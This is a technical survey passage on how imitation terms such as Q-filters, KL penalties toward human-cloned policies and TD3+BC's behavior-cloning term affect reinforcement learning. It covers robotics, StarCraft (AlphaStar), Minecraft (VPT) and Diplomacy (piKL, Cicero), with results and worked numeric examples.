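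Several studies have compared the Q-filter with a smoothly changing weight or tried to soften its decisions. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2023) pulled a policy toward one cloned from 100 trajectories of mixed quality, with a weight that fell linearly to zero over training. Replacing this schedule with a Q-filter lowered the score on all three simulated walking robots they tried, from 4,704 to 1,810 on Ant, from 7,602 to 1,631 on HalfCheetah, and from 4,065 to 3,156 on Walker2d. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the Q-filter also scored below their runs without demonstrations. The researchers attribute the drops to the filter's abrupt switching and the critic's early errors, but the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

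Bøhn and colleagues also tried an imitation weight that fell linearly to zero over 500,000 steps. Policies trained this way generally learned fastest at first, because they imitated everything. They matched the filters on pushing, but only one of five runs had any success on sliding. Bøhn and colleagues deliberately used one schedule for every task to expose this weakness, so a schedule tuned for sliding might have done better.

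In *SCAPE*, Kim, Niekum and Deshpande (2021) had a stronger reason to keep the filter. They wanted a robot to handle fragile objects, but their 25 demonstrations did not account for fragility and used too much grip force. Without the filter, the robot kept breaking the object during training, and a shrinking weight would not have identified which actions to avoid copying. With the filter, the robot learned to be careful, but the on-off decisions made the gradients oscillate and delayed convergence. For example, if the critic values the demonstrated action at −10.0 and the actor's action at −10.1, the loss applies in full, but it vanishes if the next update raises the value of the actor's action to −9.9. Kim and colleagues kept the filter but stopped using the demonstrations once the robot's success rate passed a threshold of 65% or 85%, depending on the task. From then on, the robot imitated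 its own past actions, which made its success rate higher and steadier.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, instead added a tolerance ε, so that imitation applies whenever

Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)) − ε · |Q(s, π(s))|

If ε is 0.02 and the critic gives the actor's action a value of 10, the robot still imitates a demonstrated action rated just above 9.8. The researchers used 0.02 in simulation and 0.1 on a real wheeled robot that had to drive through a partly closed door. In a simulated block-pushing task with 120 demonstrations, setting ε to zero filtered out most of the demonstration data and slowed learning. They suggest starting with a large ε and shrinking it. This would bring back a schedule, but the critic's values would still determine which demonstrated actions the robot imitates.

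A critic can help even early in training. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses a critic to select the training data for a robot policy over six rounds. Skipping selection in the first two rounds cut second-round success from 77.5% to 50% on inserting a rod and from 100% to 82.5% on stacking. One round later, the runs that had skipped it reached 87.5% and 100%. This critic selects examples, whereas the Q-filter switches a loss on and off, so the result does not refute Bøhn and colleagues' criticism of the Q-filter.

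The most direct test of the filter comes from Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*. Their method, SPReD, trains ten critics and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. One version weights the cloning loss by the estimated probability that the demonstrated action is better:

p = Φ( (Q̄_demo − Q̄_policy) / √(σ²_demo + σ²_policy) )

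Here Q̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the ten estimates for each action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the demonstrated action's mean is higher by 1 and the combined standard deviation is 2, p is 0.69, while the Q-filter would use 1. If its mean is lower by 1, p is 0.31 and the Q-filter would use 0. A second version gives no weight to demonstrated actions with a lower mean, and gives those with a higher mean a weight that grows with the difference relative to the uncertainty.

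On two-block stacking, the original filter succeeded 4.8% of the time after ten million steps, and a filter that used the average of ten critics reached 14.4%. The two SPReD versions reached 84% and 92%, so most of the gain came from the smooth weights rather than the extra critics. Nair and colleagues' 99% on two blocks is not directly comparable, because they used a different task implementation and base algorithm and reported each run's best result. When a simulated hand had to rotate a block, however, the ten-critic filter scored 85.6% and the second SPReD version 83.2%.

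Zhu and colleagues also gave the robot one expert demonstration among 99 random ones for pick-and-place. The original filter, which is meant to reject bad examples, did worse than the same algorithm without demonstrations. SPReD still performed well, but using demonstrations sometimes slowed its later learning on the tasks that required the most dexterity.

In most of these experiments the reward was a direct check on the task, such as the position of a block, so further experience could correct the critic's errors. Further experience might not correct them when the reward is itself learned, as in RLHF. If a reward model overrated some kind of answer, a Q-filter that relied on its scores would switch imitation off where the language model had learned to produce such answers. Ten critics trained on the same faulty reward could all have the same error.

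## AlphaStar: a KL penalty toward a policy cloned from human StarCraft players

The robot hand and the stacking arm could succeed by learning one good way to do each task. StarCraft II, a strategy video game, requires more variety because most strategies lose to some counter-strategy. Two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and each player sees enemy units only when they are near that player's own. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the game's highest league by combining reinforcement learning with recorded human games. Its imitation term is a KL penalty toward a behavior clone, as in RLHF.

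### Why naive exploration fails

A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. For each action, AlphaStar chooses a type of command, the units that will carry it out, a target, and when to act next, which gives about 10²⁶ possibilities. The only reward comes at the end of the game and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. Air units could make it stronger, but only if it also learns to use them well. If it builds aircraft and handles them clumsily, it wins less often than before, so reinforcement learning makes aircraft less probable. Random variation would have to produce the whole sequence at once, from the right buildings to competent flying. In the thesis *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020), one of the system's developers, gives the example of the Banshee, an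 aircraft that can turn invisible. To benefit from it, a player has to scout the opponent's defenses, construct several buildings, produce the aircraft, research invisibility, and time the attacks and retreats. A player who leaves out any of these steps does worse than one who never tries the strategy.

This problem is harder than DQfD's in Montezuma's Revenge, where random play found no reward. In StarCraft, the reward leads the learner away from the better strategy. AlphaStar also trained by playing against other agents, and strategies that work against them may fail against people.

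### How DeepMind made the anchor

Vinyals and colleagues started with 971,000 replays by players rated above 3,500 on the game's matchmaking scale, roughly the top 22%. For each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), they trained a network to predict the human's next action from everything observed so far. They then fine-tuned it on 16,000 winning replays by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games, fine-tuning raised the win rate against the built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96%. On the public game server, the cloned policies averaged a rating of 3,699, higher than 84% of human players.

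The main goal at this stage was variety. The clone can build every unit in the game, and its play differs noticeably from match to match.

Two smaller projects that followed AlphaStar's design give more detail on what makes a good anchor. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a Terran agent. Their clones' win rate against the Elite bot peaked at just over 70%, whether they learned from 4,638, 15,579 or 105,034 replays. Training on about 17,000 replays by stronger players raised it to roughly 85%. The full dataset helped only with larger batches. The best clone, trained on the full dataset and then fine-tuned on 3,458 wins by highly rated players, won more than 97% of its games.

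Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, trained a Zerg agent on 309,571 replays, and their first clone won 68% of its games. They raised the win rate to 85% by sampling rare commands more often, and idle steps less often, than they occurred in the replays. Fine-tuning on 1,500 replays with a top player raised it to 90%.

### Three uses of human data

AlphaStar first uses the clone for initialization, starting reinforcement learning from the clone's network weights. Nair and colleagues' stacking experiments showed that a good starting policy can quickly be lost, and AlphaStar adds two mechanisms that stay active throughout training.

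AlphaStar uses a KL penalty to keep the agent's policy close to a frozen copy of the policy cloned from human players. The idea comes from policy distillation, in which one network learns to match another's outputs, and it resembles kickstarting, an earlier method in which a student policy learns from a teacher. Unlike DQfD's margin loss, the penalty applies to situations from the agent's own games.

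The other mechanism encourages the agent to follow whole human strategies. Vinyals and colleagues extracted a summary, called z, from each human replay. It lists the first 20 buildings and units and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. In some training games, a main agent receives a randomly chosen z as an input and earns extra reward for following it. This *pseudo-reward* depends on the edit distance for the opening, which is the number of changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the human's. For the record of units, buildings and upgrades, it depends on how many entries differ between the agent's game and the human's. Each type of pseudo-reward is active with a probability of 25%. In other games, the agent receives no z and chooses its own strategy.

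The KL penalty keeps the agent's individual actions close to what people do, but a strategic decision such as switching to aircraft may take up only a few of the thousands of actions in a game, so it contributes little to a penalty summed over all of them. The pseudo-rewards address this by making the agent practice a different human strategy from one game to the next.

The clone also helped supply opponents. AlphaStar trained in a *league*, a growing collection of past and present agents. Besides the main agents, the league contained *exploiters*, which trained to find weaknesses in other agents and periodically restarted from the clone. According to DeepMind's announcement (2019), the league started only from agents trained by supervised learning.

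The stated purpose of AlphaStar's use of human data was to help exploration and keep strategies diverse. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) contrasts this with its own use of a KL term, which is to approximate human play during search. Still, AlphaStar picked up some human habits. Its interface let it select units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than a person can, but it did not seem to exploit this, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to the human data.

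### The direction and weight of the penalty

Vinyals and colleagues write that they "continually minimise" the KL divergence between the clone and the current policy, and they describe no decay. Their article leaves the numerical settings to supplementary files. The *SCC* and *TStarBot-X* papers include the same kind of term in their losses, also without giving its weight or schedule. Readers therefore can't compare AlphaStar's imitation weight with the β of RLHF from these papers.

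The penalty is probably a forward KL, which averages over the clone's actions. Han and colleagues, who reimplemented AlphaStar, describe their version as a distillation term toward the supervised model. They don't give its formula, but their formulas for two related penalties both put the teacher first, as forward KL does.

RLHF uses the reverse order, and the difference matters for AlphaStar's purpose. Suppose the clone starts building aircraft with probability 5% in some situation, and reinforcement learning has pushed the agent's probability down to one in a million. Forward KL is then 0.49 and keeps growing as the agent's probability shrinks, while reverse KL stays near 0.05. Suppose instead that the agent has discovered a new move that it plays half the time and the clone plays once in a thousand. Forward KL is then 0.69 and reverse KL is 2.76. With equal weights, forward KL therefore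 penalizes the agent more for dropping human options and less for adopting new ones.

### The ablation

Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of human data in a simplified setup with one map and only Protoss against Protoss. The league had main agents but no exploiters. Each agent played half of its training games against its current self and half against past versions, facing the hardest of these most often. Training lasted 10¹⁰ steps.

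| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Supervised clone, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus the strategy statistics | 1,540 |

Zero on this scale is the rating of a bot that never acts. The game's Very Easy bot scores 418 and its Elite bot 603, so the agent without human data was worse than the Very Easy bot.

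Training the clone further on wins alone raised its rating by just 84 points. Adding the KL penalty raised it by another 380. The paper gives two formulas for converting a rating gap into a win probability, which it treats as roughly equal. An 84-point gap corresponds to a 55% or 58% chance of winning, and a 380-point gap to 72% or 83%. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning therefore appeared only when the agent had to stay near human play, probably because without the penalty it lost strategies that it could not rediscover.

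The ablation provides much less evidence about the end of training. In the full system, each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps per second for 44 days. At that speed, the ablation's 10¹⁰ steps take 2.3 days, or about 5% of the full run. An agent without the penalty might have caught up later, as the baseline without demonstrations often did with DQfD. No run removed the penalty partway through, so the experiment can't show whether a fading weight, like the one in DAPG, would have produced a stronger final agent. It also can't show how much reward the penalty still takes away once training has converged.

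In the full run, AlphaStar's final ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players and more than 2,000 points above the cloned policies. The permanent KL penalty evidently allowed very large improvements over those policies.

Each row of the table builds on the one before, so the penalty's 380 points were measured on an agent that started from the clone and had no strategy statistics. The penalty might have added less if the statistics had already been in place, since both preserve variety. The article reports one rating per condition and no spread across repeated training runs. Choi adds that each rating is based on 11,000 games, which makes the rating of a given agent precise but doesn't show how much it would change in a second training run.

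The choice of test opponents may have favored agents trained on human data. The opponents were 17 agents that followed chosen strategies, such as early flying units, and 40 early agents from the full league, which had started from clones of human players. An agent that had learned only from its own games therefore faced unfamiliar styles of play. Still, its rating was below the Very Easy bot's, which is too low for this to be the main explanation, and an agent meant to play against people has to cope with human strategies anyway.

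The ablation supports using a KL penalty to keep useful behavior available while a policy learns from a sparse reward. But AlphaStar's reward was the actual result of each game, so the ablation can't show whether the penalty protects against a faulty reward model, which is a concern when training language models.

### SCC, TStarBot-X and a version on one GPU

SCC partially replicates AlphaStar with far less computation. Each agent's learner processed about 800 steps per second, compared with AlphaStar's 50,000. Wang and colleagues combined a standard policy gradient loss with a KL penalty toward their clone, to keep the policy close to human play, and also rewarded it for following human strategies. They updated only the value network for the first 50 training steps, because an untrained one could ruin the clone, as it did in the block-stacking experiments.

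SCC won five-game series against four players, two of them Grandmasters, and the closest ended 3–2. In June 2020 it beat two top professionals 2–0 each. In one of those matches, it relied on large numbers of landed Vikings (a unit that can also fly). Human players seldom do this, but some then adopted the strategy. SCC's average speed also rose during training, from 250 to about 400 actions per minute. The KL penalty therefore did not confine SCC to the most common human habits. But Wang and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so SCC's results confirm that the method works but don't show how much the penalty contributes.

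In a bachelor's thesis, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, Opanowicz (2021) trained a StarCraft agent on a single graphics card against the game's built-in bots. One version alternated reinforcement learning with further cloning on human replays. Two others used a KL penalty toward the clone in the agent's own games. The version without the penalty was the least stable, learned properly only against Easy bots, and developed the most unusual strategy. Both KL versions also learned against a mix of Easy and Medium bots. This fits the idea that imitation works better when it covers the states the agent reaches, but the version without the penalty also used a different discount factor, so the comparison is weak.

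*TStarBot-X* reports the clearest failure. Han and colleagues first copied AlphaStar's league as faithfully as they could, but with about one-thirtieth of its training speed and one-seventy-third of its rate of new game data. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few kinds of units. This happened with the human-data mechanisms in place, so those mechanisms do not guarantee diversity. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little. Wang and colleagues report no such collapse in SCC, whose agents also trained slowly, but SCC used a different race, several main agents, and exploiters that branched off from the current main agent.

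To restore variety, Han and colleagues fine-tuned their clone separately on six sets of replays, each centered on a particular unit or tactic. Some exploiters started from these specialized clones, with a stronger penalty for deviating from them. The team also wrote a few rules for the main agent, such as building anti-aircraft defenses after seeing the opponent's aircraft, and used another KL term to teach it those rules.

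They also had a weaker anchor than DeepMind. AlphaStar's clone played at the level of the Diamond league, while theirs lost some games to players in Platinum, the league below. They argue that constantly holding the main agent near such a clone kept it from improving efficiently. For the last 15 days of a 57-day run, they therefore added a second KL penalty, toward the version of the agent stored in the previous training period. This anchor moved forward with each new period, about every 12 hours. The second penalty applied only during the first four minutes of each game.

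Progress was much faster after this change, and week-long comparison runs favored the version with the moving anchor. The final agents won 35 of 36 games against four Master and Grandmaster players, although the two Masters did not specialize in Zerg. The published loss still includes the penalty toward the original clone, so the experiments show that adding a recent, stronger anchor helped, but not whether the old one did harm.

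## Minecraft and Diplomacy: a penalty that decays and a penalty that can be tuned

AlphaStar trained with a permanent penalty for diverging from a model trained to imitate human players. Two projects that reported results in 2022 used similar penalties and published their numerical settings in detail. VPT, an OpenAI system for the survival and building game Minecraft, used a penalty that shrank during training. Researchers at Meta, who built a series of agents for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, kept the penalty throughout and assumed different imitation weights for different players.

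### VPT: cloned skills as a guide to exploration

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted to clone the behavior of people who post videos of their Minecraft games. These videos show the screen but not the key presses and mouse movements, so the team recorded contractors' inputs as they played. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting a player's next action, because the later frames show the action's effect. The team then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a behavior clone on the labeled video.

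The clone had learned many skills but used them unreliably. In an hour of play it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, the workbenches that most tools require, while the contractors made 5.44. Further cloning on videos of the opening minutes of a game produced an "early-game model", which made 2.5 times as many tables as the first clone.

The reinforcement learning task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes. The agent earned reward for each item along the way, from logs and planks to iron tools, but random exploration rarely reaches even the first item. Gathering one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so a policy that attacks half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The reward can also encourage behavior that hinders later progress. The fastest way to earn the reward for cobblestone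 is to dig down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, but this leaves behind the crafting table that the agent needs for a stone pickaxe.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms encourage exploration with an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for staying random. This bonus is itself a penalty for leaving an anchor, though a poor one. With n possible actions and entropy H(π),

KL(π ‖ uniform) = log n − H(π)

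so raising the entropy brings the policy closer to choosing uniformly at random. Baker and colleagues replaced the bonus with a penalty toward the frozen pretrained policy:

L = ρ · KL(π_pretrained ‖ π)

The penalty makes the agent tend to do what a person would do when several actions look equally valuable. It is a forward KL divergence, which mainly penalizes the agent for giving up actions that humans take. Baker and colleagues cite AlphaStar for this term.

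The imitation weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by a factor of 0.9995 after every iteration, so it halved every 1,386 iterations, compared with every 13.5 for DAPG. A high weight had kept the agent from optimizing the reward, and a low one had failed to protect its skills. The decay was meant to protect skills early and eventually let the policy maximize reward, even if that meant moving far from the pretrained policy. But training lasted only about 4,000 iterations, which brings ρ down to about 0.027. The agent never trained without a penalty, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if the penalty had disappeared.

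| Starting policy | Extra term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Entropy bonus | Almost no reward; never gathers logs reliably |
| Clone of all videos | KL penalty | Reward near 13; mines iron ore and makes furnaces but does not smelt iron |
| Early-game model | KL penalty | Reward of 25; makes a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game model | None | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

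The four items in the last row are together worth at most 4 points. The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people given the same goal. People made a diamond pickaxe, the last step of the task, in 12% of episodes, far more often than the agent did.

Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 of about 1.4 million episodes, and the agent learned nothing beyond the four items that the early-game model could already make. Baker and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training erases old skills. For example, the clone's training data showed people smelting iron, but smelting earns nothing until the agent has ore, fuel and a furnace. While reinforcement learning improves log chopping, its updates can destroy a skill that has not yet earned reward. The penalty preserves such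 skills only if the clone has them to a useful degree. The agent that started from the general clone also had the penalty but never smelted iron, probably because the clone was too unlikely to do so even when it had the materials.

The comparison rests on one training run per condition, and the agent without the penalty also had no entropy bonus. That agent needed a learning rate about seven times lower, the best of five that the team tried; at the standard rate it did not even learn to collect logs. Baker and colleagues suspect that the penalty also prevents overly large policy changes early on, before the critic has learned anything. The result shows that the penalty mattered a great deal, but it does not separate the benefit of remembering human skills from the benefit of steadier updates.

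### Why self-play fails in Diplomacy

A Minecraft tree yields the same log whether or not the player behaves like a person, but success in Diplomacy depends on six other players. The seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centers, and they all submit orders at the same time. A unit usually needs support to dislodge another, and that support can come from another player's units, so players need allies. If nobody controls a majority of the centers, each player's score is the square of their number of centers divided by the sum of everyone's squares. An even split gives each player 14.3%. In the "no-press" version, players cannot exchange messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

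In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a policy that does not lose to anyone on average. That guarantee disappears when players need to cooperate, because agents that train only with copies of themselves may settle on conventions that people do not share. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, cloned a policy from more than 150,000 human games and then trained it by self-play. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, this self-play led to a breakdown in cooperation.

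Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, an agent built on human data did extremely poorly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA underperformed against six agents built on human data. A weak agent should have done badly in both cases, so the results suggest that the two kinds of agent had learned incompatible ways to play.

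### piKL: planning with a human anchor

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* introduced piKL, an algorithm that applies the imitation term while the agent is choosing a move. It assumes that each player i maximizes

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ, τᵢ is the anchor policy cloned from human games, and λ is the imitation weight. If the other players' policies were fixed, the best policy would have the same closed form as in RLHF:

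πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) · exp( Qᵢ(a) / λ )

where Qᵢ(a) is the expected score from action a. In fact the others adapt too. piKL therefore computes a policy for every player, updates the expected scores to reflect what the others are likely to do, and repeats, averaging the policies over many rounds. To keep this manageable, it considers only up to 30 actions per player, chosen from those that the clone finds most likely.

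Suppose the clone plays a certain move 10% of the time, and the move's expected score is two percentage points higher than that of the only alternative. With λ = 0.1, piKL raises the move's probability to 12%. With λ = 0.01 the probability is 45%, and with λ = 0.001 it is almost 100%.

The researchers tested how often the resulting policies' most likely move matched the human's. In chess and Go, they used an existing search method with a similar built-in penalty. It raised accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% for a clone of strong amateur chess players, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for a clone of Go professionals. With some settings, the search also won more than 90% of games against the clone. Strong players look several moves ahead and a cloned network does not, so adding search can make play both stronger and more human. This search uses a forward KL penalty, while piKL uses reverse KL, but the researchers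 did not find the difference critical for their purposes.

In Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and was about 6% more accurate. A small penalty therefore raised the score, but piKL had an advantage in this test because its opponents were copies of its own anchor. In a more varied pool of agents, it scored only slightly higher than search without an anchor, 32.9% to 31.3%.

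### A range of imitation weights

Real opponents range from beginners to experts, but a single λ treats them all as equally attached to common habits and equally sensitive to small gains. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), which replaces the single weight with a probability distribution. In each round of planning, every simulated player draws a λ at random from this distribution. The higher its λ, the more closely the player follows the clone instead of maximizing its score.

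When choosing moves, the agent usually drew λ with equal probability from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. In the example above, with the expected scores held fixed, averaging over these values gives an opponent a 64% chance of playing the better move. The agent used the lowest value, 0.0001, for its own move, so it would almost certainly play the better one. During the planning rounds, it drew its own weight at random because the other players don't know what type of player it is. On the first turn it used larger weights so that its openings would vary as human openings do.

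The team then used DiL-piKL in self-play to train two agents, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High. Both started from a clone trained on about 46,000 online games, which remained their fixed anchor throughout training. The table compares them with three other agents. BRBot learned the best response to opponents who play exactly like the clone. DNVI started from the clone but had no penalty afterwards. The scores against people come from 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent.

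| Agent | Imitation weights in self-play | Score against other agents | Score against people | Elo rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 0.01 and 0.1 | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 0.0001 and 0.1 | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 0 for itself, near-infinite for others | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI | None | 15% | – | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The scores against people have standard errors of 3 to 4 points. They clearly separate the Diplodocus agents from DORA, but not from BRBot or the best humans. The scores against other agents are more precise, but five of the eight agents in that pool also used DiL-piKL, which may have favored Diplodocus.

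Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They agreed much less on the details, with one calling Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another calling it "very weak". Their complaints about DORA were more consistent. They said it picked fights with too many neighbors, cooperated badly and misjudged how people would respond.

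Starting from a human clone was not enough to keep DNVI close to human play. During training, both DNVI and DORA became worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and stayed accurate. When DiL-piKL was used only to choose moves, with networks trained purely on human games, it scored no better than ordinary search. The large gains came when the networks had also learned through self-play with DiL-piKL. After that training, the critic estimates how a position will turn out if the other players act somewhat like people.

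In Minecraft, the penalty has to preserve a skill only until the skill earns reward, whereas the Diplomacy agent continues to need it. DORA's scores were correct, but they came from games against copies of itself, so further training could not teach it how people play. If the penalty in Diplodocus's self-play had faded to zero, the agent would probably have drifted in the same way, although Bakhtin and colleagues did not test this. Like the Diplomacy agents, a language model assistant has to work with people, but its reward model learns from human judgments, so the reward carries some information about human expectations that DORA's score lacked.

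Diplodocus also shows that an agent can depend on a human anchor without copying people closely. Its weight of 0.0001 barely restricts its own moves after the first turn, and the anchor matters mainly for predicting the other players. BRBot predicted them using the clone alone, and Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to blunders that people seldom make.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied a similar design to Hanabi, a cooperative card game. It used a range of weights to model players of different skill and then trained a partner for them. It used the same clone as the anchor throughout, to keep the partner from drifting from human conventions.

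### Cicero: an anchor that depends on conversation

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private messages before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes Cicero, an agent that uses a language model to write messages and piKL to choose moves. Cicero's anchor is a clone that predicts each player's orders from both the board and the conversation, so a promise changes the orders Cicero expects.

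In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will retreat, and begins to withdraw its own forces. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and keeps its defenses in place. In a third version, England agrees to leave only if France vacates two valuable positions. Cicero moves its fleet back but leaves its armies in place because the critic rates the full concession as too dangerous. A pure clone can learn false associations between messages and moves, and the critic helps guard against them.

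Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, give the settings. To predict other players, Cicero used six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3. It increased them when the outcome of a position was unusually uncertain, since people may then be less sensitive to small differences in value, and multiplied them by ten on the first turn. For its own move, it chose the action with the highest value of

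uᵢ(a) + λ · log τᵢ(a)

with λ = 0.003. If the clone gives one move a probability of 50% and another 5%, Cicero picks the less likely move only if it is worth at least 0.7 percentage points more in expected score. This is enough to make Cicero keep its moves consistent with its messages when the alternatives are about equally good.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told they were playing with an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Cicero used its complete system in every game, including the dialogue model and message filters, so the league results don't show how much of its success came from the anchor.

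## TD3+BC: one added line for learning from a fixed dataset

AlphaStar, the robot arms and the Diplomacy agents all tried out actions during training, so their results eventually exposed actions that looked good but worked badly. A learner with only a fixed dataset can't test its actions this way. TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu published in 2021, addresses this problem by adding one imitation term to a standard algorithm. Many later offline methods build on it or use it as a baseline.

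### How a critic's errors grow

The base algorithm, TD3, is a successor to DDPG, which Nair and colleagues used for block stacking. Both algorithms have a critic and an actor.

Suppose a motor command runs from −1 to 1. In one state, the logged commands lie between −0.2 and 0.2 and average 0, and their true values rise steadily from 98 to 102. The critic correctly learns this slope of 10 per unit but extends it to commands that the log doesn't contain, so it predicts 110 for a command of 1. That command actually makes the robot fall and is worth 20. The actor follows the slope to 1, and the log has no data there to correct the critic's estimate.

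The error then spreads to other states. For a logged action with reward r and next state s′, the critic's training target is

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

where γ is the discount factor. The reward and the next state come from the log, but the next action comes from the actor, so the target contains whatever the critic wrongly believes about that action. Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe how such errors accumulate over training until the policy itself goes wrong. For a sense of scale, let γ be 0.99, and let the critic overrate the actor's choice by 1 in every state, on top of the error it inherits from its target. The total error E then satisfies E = 1 + 0.99E, so it grows to 100.

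As a safeguard, TD3 already trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. But both critics lack data in the same places, so both can extrapolate the same misleading trend.

### The added term

The TD3+BC objective follows from the common template with imitation weight w. The critic stands in for the reward. The anchor is the unknown behavior that produced the log, and the learner has only samples of it, so behavior cloning's log-probability of the recorded action a can measure closeness. If the actor's output is the center of a bell curve with a fixed width σ, then

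−log π(a|s) = (π(s) − a)² / 2σ² + constant

Maximizing the critic's value while keeping this quantity small means maximizing Q(s, π(s)) − w · (π(s) − a)², with the factor 1/2σ² absorbed into w. Dividing by w and writing λ for 1/w gives the TD3+BC objective, an average over the dataset:

maximize: λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Because the distance term averages over logged actions, it corresponds to forward KL. At the maximum, the pull of the critic balances the pull of the data:

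π(s) = average logged action + (λ/2) · slope of Q

With λ = 0.025, the actor in the example settles at a command of 0.125, inside the logged range, instead of running to 1.

The only other change to TD3 is to rescale every feature of the state to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the dataset.

### Normalizing the critic

For commands between −1 and 1, the squared distance can never exceed 4, but the critic's values have whatever scale the reward has. A fixed λ would therefore mean something different in every task. Fujimoto and Gu set

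λ = α / (average of |Q(s, a)|)

with α = 2.5. They compute the average on each training batch and treat it as a constant when updating the actor. In the example, the average is 100, which gives the λ of 0.025 used above. The imitation weight 1/λ is thus always 0.4 times the critic's average absolute value.

The table shows where the actor settles when the rewards change.

| Rewards | Average value | Slope | Command with λ fixed at 0.025 | Command with normalized λ |
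|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| All multiplied by 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 (the limit) | 0.125 |
| 1 added at every step | 200 | 10 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but with a fixed λ it would make the actor choose the command that makes the robot fall. With normalization, λ drops to 0.0025 and the actor's command stays the same. Normalization also helps when extrapolation error inflates the critic's values. If they all grew tenfold by mistake, a fixed λ would let them overwhelm the imitation term when the critic was least reliable.

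The last row shows that the formula corrects for the scale of the reward but not for a constant added to it. In a task that never ends early, adding 1 to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, but it raises every value by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The normalized actor then moves only half as far from the data.

### Results on D4RL

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on D4RL, a public collection of logged data. They used three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) with five datasets each, recorded from policies that ranged from random to expert. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The table gives total scores over the 15 datasets, with standard deviations over five training runs, and the time for a million training steps.

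| Method | Total score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 979.3 ± 33.4 | 39 minutes |
| Fisher-BRC | 974.6 ± 108.3 | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| CQL | 764.3 ± 61.5 | 4 hours 11 minutes |
| Behavior cloning | 595.3 ± 91.5 | – |

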